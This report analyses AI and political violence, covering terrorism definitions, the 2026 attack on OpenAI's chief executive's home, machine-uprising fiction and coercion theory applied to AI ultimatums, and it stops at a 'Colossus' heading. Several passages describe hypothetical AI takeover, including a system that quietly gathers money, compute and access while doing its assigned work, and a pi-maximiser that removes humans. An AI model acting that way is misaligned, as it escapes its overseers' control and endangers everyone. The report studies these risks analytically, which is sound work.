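# AI, Political Violence and the Idea of a Machine Uprising: Ultimatums, Extinction and Terrorism

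## What counts as terrorism, catastrophe and a machine uprising

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in discussions of human extinction in several ways. In films and novels, machines turn on the people who made them. Researchers who study catastrophic risk describe AI systems that could gain power over humanity without any ill will toward it. Chatbots have produced text that threatens their users. At least one person who fears that AI will end humanity is accused of trying to kill the head of a company that builds it.

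The phrase "AI threat" covers all of these, so it is too broad to describe any of them well. A prosecutor, a software engineer and a scholar of religious sects could each spend years studying AI threats and share almost no evidence or methods. Telling the threats apart requires a few terms, of which "terrorism" is the most disputed.

### Terrorism and its audience

Terrorism here means violence by non-state actors for a political, religious or ideological end, usually to coerce people beyond the victims or send them a message. Most parts of that definition have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007) recounts that the word first referred to state violence, the reign of terror that the Jacobins imposed on France in 1793 and 1794. The Jacobins used the word of themselves without embarrassment. Anarchists and revolutionaries adopted it in the nineteenth century,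 mostly for the assassination of kings and officials. Throughout these changes, its meaning has included violence and intimidation.

Philosophers disagree about who the victims of terrorism must be. Per Bauhn's wide definition covers violence against anybody, if the attacker means to intimidate people and reach a political goal by it. C.A.J. Coady and Igor Primoratz prefer narrow definitions, which cover only violence against non-combatants or innocent people. On a narrow definition, insurgents who kill a minister because of his part in the government's policy commit political assassination, which may be just as wrong as bombing a tea shop but is not terrorism. For Primoratz, the injustice that the attackers complain of need not be real. If they blame their victim for it, and have a credible idea of what makes a person responsible, then the victim is not "innocent" in his technical sense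 and the attack is not terrorism. Killing an AI executive whom the attacker blames for endangering humanity might therefore count as assassination, but killing the company's receptionist would not.

The definition above is broad, like those historians normally use. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide who is to blame for the dangers of AI before classifying a crime.

The intended message causes more difficulty. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, runs the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks since 1970. The firm that gathered the early data looked for violence that worked "through fear, coercion, or intimidation". The present rule, which START's *Data Collection Methodology* sets out, is looser. Every entry must be an intentional act or threat of violence by a non-state actor, and it must also meet two of these three criteria:

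- the act aimed at a political, economic, religious or social goal;
- there is evidence that the attacker meant to coerce, intimidate or convey a message to an audience larger than the immediate victims;
- the act fell outside international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs armed conflict.

Since an attack has to meet only two of the criteria, a political attack outside the laws of war is included in the database even if the attacker had no audience in mind. When START does apply the audience criterion, only one planner or decision-maker needs to have had that intention. START's newer *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Codebook* (2025) has a similar test for the related category of "targeted violence", in which a wish to publicise the attacker or his grievance can replace any attempt to coerce. Many other definitions, including the FBI's, are stricter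 because they include an attempt to intimidate or coerce.

For ordinary terrorism, this is mostly a dispute about classification. It becomes harder to resolve when the attacker wants to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to receive the message. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reply that only the intention to send a message matters, and that the attacker might be addressing God, nature or a species that comes after ours. But they don't rely much on this argument. They include any extremist violence by a non-state actor, and accept that some of it is, strictly speaking, mass murder. That seems right for scholars studying the worst outcomes, but it would be a bad rule for a prosecutor, because whether a crime is legally terrorism can depend on the very intention that the rule sets aside.

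### Catastrophe, extinction and the dispute over tyranny

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to human life or civilisation across the world. Disasters whose harm is confined to one region do not count. A terrorist nuclear bomb in New York would be a catastrophe, but Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that it would not threaten humanity as a whole, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences. An asteroid one to two kilometres across would qualify, because by their account it would destroy agriculture worldwide and directly kill a substantial fraction of the world's population.

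Existential harm lies at the far end of the same scale. It means human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, and Kallenborn and Ackerman include anything so close to either that the difference does not matter. Unlike extinction, a collapse leaves survivors, but both end the world as people know it, whereas the world might recover from a lesser catastrophe.

Some authors, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, add a third item, a permanent worldwide totalitarian order. They argue that humanity would survive but never become what it could have been. Other scholars reject the addition, and Kallenborn and Ackerman treat it as a separate category, partly because it changes so much of the analysis. Many more people have wanted to rule everyone than to kill everyone, so the list of possible perpetrators grows. Their methods would differ too, because a would-be world ruler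 needs subjects and would have no use for a weapon that kills everyone. The response to terrorism could also become a source of existential harm, if frightened governments build systems of total surveillance and a tyrant later inherits them.

One reason to keep tyranny separate from extinction is that extinction is permanent by definition, while no one living under a dictatorship can know that it will last forever. Still, the dispute matters more for AI than for most other dangers, because an AI system could rule over humanity while keeping everyone alive and fed. That would be existential harm in Bostrom and Ord's sense, but possibly not in the narrower one. Below, existential harm means extinction or collapse unless an author uses the wider sense.

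### Tool, target, cause and agent

AI can play four roles in a violent threat. It is the attacker's tool when, for example, an extremist group writes its propaganda with a language model. It is the target when somebody attacks an AI company, its staff or its buildings. It is the cause when beliefs about AI motivate the attacker. It is the agent when an AI system does the harm without a person directing it to.

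Scholars of terrorism have written a good deal about AI as a tool, where a human still makes the threat and the open question is how much more damage the tool allows. This report is about AI as a target, a cause and an agent.

Target and cause often go together, but AI can be one without being the other. A gang that robs a chip warehouse for money attacks the AI industry without holding any view of it. Someone who shot a politician for failing to ban AI would have AI as a cause but would not be targeting an AI company. An AI system can also go from being a tool to being an agent. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider terrorists who might build or release, without safeguards, an artificial superintelligence (a system better than humans at every cognitive task). The system is their tool when they release it. If it then pursues a goal they cannot steer, it becomes the agent, and they may be among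 its victims.

The same paper gives an example of how an AI agent could kill all of humanity without malice, as a side effect of its task. A superintelligence whose only task was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire physical resources without limit, because more computers would help. It would also have a reason to remove anything that might interrupt the calculation. The paper quotes Bostrom, who writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

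The pi machine shows why three similar terms need separate definitions. A **machine uprising** is a story, modelled on human revolt, in which machines turn on their makers together and on purpose, out of something like a grievance or an ambition. An **AI takeover** is the researchers' scenario, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, whatever their motive. The pi machine would carry out a takeover but not an uprising, because it acts alone and has no grievance against anyone. **Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. It can occur without a takeover. For example, a program that copied itself between computers faster than people could delete it would be out of control but might have no power over anyone.

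So evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others. A demonstration that engineers cannot reliably shut a system down would be relevant to loss of control. Showing that the system could win a struggle with humanity would take much more evidence, and showing that it aimed for one would take more still.

### Three senses of "extinction as a choice"

People also speak of extinction as something that somebody chooses, and they mean at least three things by it.

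In the uprising story, the machines often give humanity an ultimatum, which is a demand with a time limit and a threatened punishment for refusal. Humanity must submit or die, and this is a limited choice because the machines set the terms. The ultimatum forces this choice only if the threat is credible, meaning humanity has reason to believe the machines can and would carry it out.

Some people hold the pro-extinction view that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, with or without a successor. They are not necessarily willing to kill for it, and someone who hopes that humanity will dwindle peacefully as people stop having children threatens nobody. An omnicidal agent is a person or group that would destroy humanity if able to, whether or not a philosophy motivates them. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would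 choose to exterminate humanity, some of them out of despair or delusion.

The remaining sense is an accusation against AI developers. Critics charge that developers believe their systems might end humanity but keep building them, risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. This can be true even if no developer wants anyone dead, because the accusation is that they knowingly take the risk. A common defence is that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway, so stopping would make nobody safer. If that is correct, it affects how much extra risk any one company adds, but the people exposed to that risk still haven't consented to it.

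### Four cases

Four cases that a headline might file under "AI threat" come out very differently in these terms.

In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan, who has pleaded not guilty. The criminal complaint describes a document in his possession that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If the complaint is accurate, he feared extinction and blamed the people building AI for it. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows an aim to change public policy or coerce officials. START's rule would probably require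 less to count it as terrorism. Primoratz might call the attack on the house attempted assassination, but not the alleged threat later that day to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill anyone inside. All of these tests depend on what the attacker intended, and the accused man's lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The attack was a local crime, not a global catastrophe, even if fear of extinction motivated it.

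A doomsday cult, by contrast, may aim at existential catastrophe but cause far less harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to set off an apocalyptic war and killed thirteen people. Its violence counts as terrorism on almost any definition, since even an attempt to provoke others into war carries a tacit message. It fits "extinction as a choice" less neatly, because Aum's leader planned to emerge from the ruins as a new Christ. AI played none of the four roles in this case, but such groups matter here because a later one could look to AI for the means of destruction, or for something to replace humanity. Police and intelligence services have the familiar task of finding people with such motives and watching what they are able to do.

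If a chatbot tells its user in the middle of an ordinary conversation to obey by midnight or be ruined, the message has the form of an ultimatum, with a demand, a deadline and a punishment. Definitions of terrorism don't help much here because they assume someone with a goal and an intention, and whether a chatbot has either is an open question. It is more useful to start with whether the chatbot could carry out the threat. A program that can only write text to one person could not, though it may frighten him badly. The same message would be more serious from a program with access to his email and bank account. An investigator would need to answer the technical questions of why the system produced the message and what it could access.

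An AI system could take power without announcing anything or making a threat. It could do its assigned work while gathering money, computing power and access until no one could stop it. AI would be the agent, and the harm could be existential, but the vocabulary of terrorism would barely apply because there would be no demand, no audience and perhaps no human perpetrator. Extinction would be a choice only in the sense that the developers took a gamble, and only if they had known of the risk. After the attack in San Francisco, investigators had surveillance footage, a written statement and a suspect on the same day. A covert takeover would offer none of these, and the people who built and supervised the system would have to find the evidence before it succeeded.

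## How fiction tells the story of a machine uprising

In films and novels, a machine uprising happens in the open, unlike a covert takeover. In its fullest form, the story has five elements: a class of machines that acts as one, a grievance (usually servitude), a declared intention to act on it, an open war between two sides, and a human resistance. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls rebellion "the most potent of all our AI fears" and traces it from a Czech play of 1920 to HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the android hosts of the television series *Westworld*.

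Few versions have all five elements. Some of the best known leave out two or three, and in others the humans are the attackers.

### Who starts the war

All five appear in Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. Čapek's Robots are artificial people made of synthetic flesh, and an island factory sells them in huge numbers as workers and soldiers. In the English version of 1923, a Robot named Radius smashes some statues and refuses to work. He tells Helena, the wife of the factory's manager, that he doesn't want a master, and then that he wants "to be master over people". The same day, a ship brings bales of leaflets in which the first international organisation of Robots proclaims man "an outlaw in the universe" and commands Robots everywhere to kill all mankind. The Robots are to save the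 factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

The leaflet is an order addressed only to Robots, and it offers humanity no terms. By the time the managers read it, the Robots hold the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships, and outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. On the island, only a few managers resist, from behind an electrified railing. One of them, Busman, goes out to buy the Robots off with half a billion in banknotes and dies when he touches the railing. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands.

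Čapek's characters disagree about why the Robots revolted. Dr Gall, the factory's scientist, confesses that he altered a few hundred Robots to make them more irritable. Helena had asked him to give the Robots souls because she hoped they would hate people less if they were more human. Busman calculates that one Robot in a million was altered and blames the sheer number of Robots instead. Alquist blames the humans for making Robots in pursuit of profit and progress.

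Humanity is also dying out before the Robots attack. Women have stopped having children, apparently because the Robots have made people superfluous. The universities petition the factory to restrict production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments want more Robots for their armies. So the manufacturers know that their product may end humanity, and they keep making it. Critics now accuse AI developers of much the same thing. Busman even offers a version of the developers' defence, that demand controls output, not management.

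Samuel Butler imagined machines as a single race in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. He treats levers, watches and steam engines as a new kingdom of life that evolves much faster than animals do because people breed the machines. But his machines have no grievance and attack nobody. He expects them to treat people mostly kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they will depend on people to repair them and build their successors. Humans lose their supremacy gradually, as more of them spend their lives tending machines.

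The letter's only declaration of war is Butler's own call for "war to the death" against the machines. He calls for every machine to be destroyed and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. He is partly joking (at one point he pictures a fertile union between two steam engines), but his point about dependence is serious. Dependence also ruins Čapek's Robots, who kill everybody who knows how to make a Robot, find that they can't reproduce, and lose eight million of their number in a year.

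Humans also start the war in the backstory of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Some ten thousand years before the novel begins, people rose against thinking machines, destroyed them and banned building more. Readers often take the war's name, the Butlerian Jihad, as a nod to Butler. Harper's Magazine's *The Gods of Logic* (2024) opens with this war, "a great revolt that spread like wildfire". One of Herbert's characters explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but that this only let other people with machines enslave them. The grievance is again servitude, but here the slaves and at least some of the masters are human.

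*The Terminator* (1984) is the best-known depiction of the war itself. Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The survivors organise a resistance, and Skynet sends a machine back in time to kill the mother of the resistance's leader before he is born. The film has the war and the resistance but little else from the list. Skynet doesn't complain of servitude or issue a manifesto, and its machines act together because a single system commands them.

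Human resistance to robots was common in American science fiction long before *The Terminator*. According to the historian Dustin Abnet, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, in the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s, white men outwitted and overpowered robots that the writers thought should have been their slaves. Unlike the survivors in *The Terminator*, who fight to stay alive, the heroes of those stories fight to regain their authority.

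### The robot as a slave

Abnet's heroes are putting down a slave revolt, and Kanta Dihal reads robot uprisings in general the same way. In *Enslaved Minds* (2020), a chapter on *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, she compares fictional uprisings with the long history of real slave revolts. Her argument starts from the dream of a life of ease, which people in the past achieved by making an exploited underclass work for them. Machines seem to offer the same ease without a victim, and perhaps they do as long as they supply only physical labour. Giving them minds raises a new ethical problem, because if human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine might be right to break free as well.

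Čapek's text supports this reading. On what he calls the last day of civilisation, Domin, the factory's manager, says he wanted to make mankind an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves". When the Robots win, Radius orders Alquist to work, build and serve. Alquist later asks why they destroyed humanity, and Radius replies that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history.

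Still, Radius wants more than his freedom, because as soon as he refuses a master, he wants to become one. Even if the Robots had a just cause for revolt, it wouldn't justify killing every man and woman on Earth. Resentment is a poor explanation for the uprising in *The Terminator*, because Skynet's motive is closer to self-defence.

Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising* features Gregory Hampton of Howard University, who thinks the story has more to do with anxieties over slavery than with robots. If he is right, its popularity is evidence about societies that kept slaves, not about what machines will do. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose view Molinsky also reports, rejects the moral worry about enslaving robots. She believes robots will never be self-aware and that people should therefore embrace the idea of them as slaves.

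### Four hopes and four fears

Dihal and Stephen Cave have also tried to map the whole range of stories about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes they found into four kinds, each with a matching fear:

- **immortality**, the hope for a much longer life, and **inhumanity**, the fear of losing one's identity in the process;
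- **ease**, the hope for a life free of work, and **obsolescence**, the fear of becoming redundant;
- **gratification**, the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires, and **alienation**, the fear that people will no longer need each other;
- **dominance**, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and **uprising**, the fear that it will turn against them.

In every pair, whether people get the hope or the fear depends on whether they control the AI. Dominance is the clearest example. A government that wants to defeat its enemies with AI needs a system that can plan, fight and overcome human opposition, and those are the abilities it would least want turned against it. Dihal argues more generally in a lecture that the qualities machines would need to fulfil human hopes also give them the autonomy to choose not to. She and Cave trace the persistence of stories about robot revolts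 to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

On this account, the uprising begins when somebody builds a machine to overpower other people, before any machine has a grievance. Skynet was a defence network. The Robots in *R.U.R.* learnt to fight because European governments bought them as soldiers, and Dr Gall calls making soldiers of them a crime.

The scheme is an interpretation, and other readers might have grouped the same 300 works differently. It also describes English-language Western stories and may not fit stories from elsewhere. Japanese fiction more often shows AI as a friend or a tool, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and Cave and Dihal's research centre. The usual picture of an intelligent machine is the T-800 from *The Terminator* in Britain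 and Doraemon, a blue robot cat, in Japan.

### What a British survey measured

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of the British public's views on the eight ideas. For the BBC, a market research firm surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted their answers to represent the population. Respondents who had heard of AI read a short definition of it, then judged the ideas in random order without being told which were hopes and which were fears.

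Some 44% of respondents had come across the idea of an uprising, behind only obsolescence (55%) and ease (53%). When they rated it on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, 45% chose one of the three most concerned scores and 7% one of the three most excited. Obsolescence and alienation worried more people, at 51% each. An uprising seemed likely to 30% of respondents and unlikely to 16%, while more than half were in neither group. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them in their lifetime.

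However, respondents were judging the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention revolt, war or ill will. Someone who expected computers to run the economy well could have called it likely. The 30% is therefore a poor measure of how many people expected machines to rebel. It may be closer to the share who expected some form of AI takeover, or something milder.

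The answers on dominance give the scheme some support. "Smarter weapons" for "our" military was presented as a hope, but 34% of respondents were concerned about it and only 17% were excited. Respondents seem to have noticed, unprompted, that this hope also involves a fear.

Cave and colleagues found only hints about whether films caused these fears. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but just 14 mentioned fiction and only two of those named *The Terminator*, too few, in their view, to draw conclusions from. They were also surprised that poorer and less educated respondents were less aware of the uprising idea (39% against 47%), because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with pictures of the Terminator. If those pictures were the main source of the idea, one might expect these respondents to be more aware of it.

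The fear is also much older than *The Terminator*. British newspapers of the 1940s warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products", according to Oxford University Press's blog (2018). When a pilot version of Alan Turing's ACE computer later went on public display, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The film may have given people an image of an old fear without making them more afraid. To test this, a researcher could show one group a picture of the T-800 and another a picture of a data centre, then ask both the same questions about the risks of AI. Cave and colleagues recommended similar research into where people get their ideas about AI and whether other stories would change them.

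Their own figures predate ChatGPT, which Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) credits with finally making AI real to the public. They can't show what people in Britain think in 2026, let alone people elsewhere.

### What a danger needs and what only a plot needs

The grievance is the easiest of the five elements to leave out. Skynet has little grievance, and the pi machine has none. A grievance gives the audience a motive it recognises and the actors something to play. The Royal Society report makes the similar point that film and television need bodies, so intelligent machines on screen tend to look and feel like people.

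Machines would be making a mistake if they declared their intentions, because they would warn anyone who could still switch them off. The manifesto in *R.U.R.* is useful because it tells scattered Robots what to do and when, but software might not need one. Copies of the same program could exchange ordinary messages, or perhaps reach the same decision without communicating. The machines would have a reason to speak to humanity only if they wanted something from it, as in the ultimatums of *Colossus* and *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

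Unity among the machines is harder to dismiss, because one system would be easier to stop than many working together. But a single system with enough access might not need others, and machines can kill on a huge scale without being united. In *R.U.R.*, before the revolt reaches the island, Helena reads that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. Domin plans to prevent another revolt by building Robots of different colours and languages in every country and teaching them to hate each other. This might prevent an uprising, but it would not stop such massacres and could easily cause more.

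The war in these stories has two sides mostly so that the audience knows whom to cheer for. An essay in Overland, an Australian magazine, calls robots "one of the last acceptable Thems that an Us requires". A real conflict would probably be messier. Companies and governments would have their own systems, and some people would keep defending a dangerous system because they profited from it or relied on it.

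A plot needs a human resistance because audiences want to see people with a chance. An existential danger, by contrast, requires that people can't resist effectively or don't notice in time that they should.

An exciting story about a machine uprising needs machines with enough power and access to do great harm, a goal or an order that leads them to do it, and people who can't or won't turn them off. Risk researchers describe takeover in similar terms. Fiction is surprisingly good at explaining why people don't stop the machines. Butler understood that people could come to depend on machines too much to destroy them, and Čapek that shareholders and armies could make it unthinkable to stop building them. When Helena asks in Čapek's play R.U.R. whether anyone has demanded an end to production, Dr Gall answers that nobody has the courage, because people would stone to death anyone who did.

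### Whether the stories mislead

Critics of uprising stories worry that they draw attention to the wrong problems. The Royal Society report argues that false fears of humanoid robots can distract from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which make less gripping stories. Governments might then regulate the wrong things, or patients might miss out on useful technology. The report summarizes four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it offers informed opinion about the effects of stories but doesn't measure how large those effects are.

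Fiction sometimes reaches officials. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, rules for obedient robots that he invented as a storytelling device. She finds this "slightly terrifying". The stories may also reach the machines, because developers train language models on text that includes them.

The uprising story can also make people take a danger less seriously. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses Nick Bostrom's warnings as science fiction. It says Bostrom expects intelligent machines to be hostile, then mocks his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But the paperclip machine isn't hostile to anyone. The columnist seems to have read the malice of film machines into an argument that doesn't depend on it, then rejected the argument because it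 resembled a film.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public reason about whether scenarios such as a machine uprising are plausible. People can dismiss a fear once they have seen it worked out in detail, and when they read a novel they may fairly consider a fear that would otherwise sound too far-fetched. The Royal Society report partly agrees, recommending that AI researchers use familiar films to start a conversation and then explain what is implausible about them.

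Both sides have a point, and which is right in a given case depends on what people remember of the story. A story can make a danger easy to understand but can't show that it is likely, and the most memorable scenes often show things that aren't necessary for a real danger. In *R.U.R.*, the universities' petitions and the shareholders' refusal give a fair idea of what worries critics of AI companies, but somebody who remembered only the manifesto would wait for machines to declare war.

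## Ultimatums: submit or be destroyed

An ultimatum leaves the other side a way out, unlike the Robots' manifesto in *R.U.R.* In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons define a full-blown ultimatum as a specific demand with a deadline and a threatened punishment. Their book is about states that use threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it has begun, which they consider defensive. They call it blackmail when the threat is meant to make the victim hand over something of value.

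"Submit or be destroyed" looks like blackmail, since the machines are demanding that humans give up their freedom. Machines in films tend to describe it as defence, saying they are putting a stop to the wars that humans kept starting.

### Deterring and compelling

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which uses threats to keep someone from acting, from what he calls compellence, which uses threats to make someone act. In one of his examples, a driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, because another driver would have to cause any collision. A second driver who wants him to move has a harder task, because he must drive at the parked car so fast that he can no longer stop, yet still leave the first driver time to get out of the way.

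A threat meant to deter can stand indefinitely, but one meant to compel needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline is hard to set because it must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it doesn't have to. The demand is also harder to state than in deterrence. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. "Submit" is vaguer than either, since it might mean giving up nuclear weapons or taking orders forever.

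Enormous punishments also suit deterrence better than they suit threats meant to force action. Someone who sets a trip-wire can threaten far more damage than the thing it guards is worth, because nothing explodes if the threat works. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless another person moves is less effective. Schelling argues that nobody will believe the threat until the bomb is thrown, and by then the damage is done. So a threatener who wants action often starts with a punishment he can sustain and continues it until the target gives in.

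A threat meant to stop someone from acting and a threat meant to make him act both need an assurance that he will be safe if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot for standing still. Someone making that kind of threat confirms the assurance every day he doesn't shoot, but someone who says "move back a mile" can't show in advance that he won't ask for a second mile, unless he has a long record of keeping his word.

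### How often ultimatums work

In *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, Sweijs (2023) compiled a dataset of 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020 and sorted them into four types: dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs, and brinkmanship. According to HCSS, the research institute in The Hague where he works, the targets complied in almost half of the cases. In most of the cases that escalated, the threatener still got what it had demanded. Sweijs described similar results from 86 cases in a 2017 newspaper interview, which HCSS republished. Half of the targets had refused, and the threateners then used force or other pressure and eventually got their way nine times out of ten.

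That is a better record than threats have in general. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, and another in which the stronger side got what it wanted in only 36 percent of cases. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. A government that announces a deadline and a violent punishment is often already willing to fight, and it may choose opponents it expects to beat. The nine in ten also include cases where the threat failed and the government then won by force.

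Putting a demand as an ultimatum may matter less than people assume. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) analyses mathematical models of bargaining between states. It shows that for any stable outcome of a complicated negotiation, some take-it-or-leave-it offer would produce the same risk of war and the same division of benefits.

These studies are of limited help in understanding ultimatums that threaten extinction, because the governments in them had to keep dealing with other governments afterwards and so had some reason to keep their word.

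### The target's calculation

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a rational target as asking two questions. How likely is the threatener to carry out the threat if I resist, and how likely is it to leave me alone if I comply? A little algebra combines the answers. Let

- *d* be the damage that the punishment would do;
- *c* be the cost of complying;
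- *q* be the chance of punishment after refusal;
- *r* be the chance of punishment after compliance.

A target that refuses can expect to lose *q* × *d*. A target that complies loses *c* for certain and can expect to lose a further *r* × *d*. Complying therefore pays when

*c* < (*q* − *r*) × *d*.

Suppose that the damage from punishment is 100, complying itself means a loss of 30, and the chance of punishment after a refusal, *q*, is 0.5. The expected loss from refusing is then 50. If the chance of punishment after compliance is 0.1, the expected loss from complying is 30 plus 10, or 40, and the target should give in. If that chance is 0.3, the expected loss from complying is 30 plus 30, or 60, and the target should refuse. The threat is equally severe and credible in both cases, which differ only in how far the target trusts the promise to spare it.

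Making a threat stronger can therefore backfire. Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a threat more credible but an assurance less so, because a state that would easily win a war can make more demands later. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to some disputed islands. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

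When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that officials might have been a better sample than the general public. The crisis was also hypothetical, so respondents had nothing to lose.

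### When the punishment is extinction

Extinction makes *d* enormous. If *d* is ten million and *c* is still 30, complying is the better choice if refusal raises the chance of destruction by more than three in a million. By that reasoning, anyone who threatened to end the world could get almost anything they demanded, however unlikely they were to succeed.

But the inequality multiplies *d* by the difference between *q* and *r*, not by *q* alone. If the machines will destroy humanity whatever people do, *r* equals *q*, the right-hand side is zero, and even the smallest concession is wasted. Something like this happened in Iraq in the 1990s. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, describes how Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions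 without them, and he chose defiance.

An enormous *d* also makes the calculation useless in practice, because nobody can estimate a difference of three in a million between two chances that are both guesses. A far-fetched threat might be slightly more likely to come true if people give in, perhaps because they hand over something the threatener needed. The estimated sign of *q* − *r* would then be wrong, and multiplying by ten million would make the error bigger.

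Complying can also do enormous harm. Some people will think permanent obedience half as bad as extinction, and for them complying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of destruction by more than half. Bostrom and Ord count permanent tyranny as an existential harm, so on their view both options in an ultimatum demanding permanent obedience are existential harms.

A powerful AI system would find it hard to convince people that it would spare them if they submitted. It would have no long record of sparing people who complied, and it might become stronger every year. This is a commitment problem, because the system can't bind its later self to a promise that it will have reason to break. Disarming makes the problem worse by removing the target's means of punishing a broken promise. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear programme in 2003 after Britain and the United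 States had worked hard to reassure him, but eight years later their air power helped to topple him. Pauly also points out that targets often face several threateners at once, and a promise from one AI system wouldn't bind the others.

The credibility of an ultimatum also depends on whether the machines need people alive. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive knows that a dead man can't tell them. Machines that depended on humans to run power stations would be in the pirate's position. Their promise to spare humanity would be easy to believe, but their threat to exterminate it would not. Machines that didn't need people could carry out the threat but would have little reason to keep the promise.

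Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* argues that "the expectation of more violence" changes people's behaviour, not the damage already done. A state that punishes one opponent may frighten the next. After extinction there is no next opponent on Earth, so a machine that cared only about results would gain nothing by carrying out its threat as a lesson. It could coerce people much more effectively by destroying one city and threatening another. It might still kill everyone for practical reasons, as the pi machine would, but it would have had those reasons before it made any demand.

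### The robot police

*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) ends with an ultimatum. Klaatu, a visitor from space who has landed in Washington with a robot named Gort, tells an audience of scientists and others that the planets he represents have created a race of robots to police them. The robots attack any aggressor automatically, and nobody can take that power back from them. Earth may run its own affairs and join the other planets in peace, but if it carries its violence into space, the robots will reduce it to a cinder.

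Klaatu's threat is closer to deterrence than to an ultimatum in George's sense. He sets no deadline and mostly wants to stop humans from doing something they haven't yet done. The robots are a trip-wire of the kind Schelling describes, and they solve the problem of motive because nobody has to decide to destroy a planet after the threat has failed. The other planets, which live under the same rule, would also see what had happened to Earth.

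Klaatu also handles the assurance well. Earlier in the film he stops electricity almost everywhere on Earth for half an hour, but spares hospitals and aircraft in flight. This shows that he could do terrible harm and that he takes care not to. The demand is also modest, since it restricts only people who plan to invade other planets. Because *c* and *r* are low and *q* is high, the audience should accept if it believes him.

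An automatic punishment can be triggered by mistake. Soldiers shoot Klaatu before he can give his speech, and Gort, who might destroy the Earth in response, kills two guards. He stops only because a woman named Helen repeats a phrase that Klaatu taught her. If she had forgotten it, billions of people might have died for something a few soldiers did. Since the phrase works, the robots' power may not be quite as irrevocable as Klaatu claims, and people get to hear his speech only because Gort could be stopped. When the punishment is this easy to trigger, *r* can't be zero even for a peaceful planet.

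### Colossus

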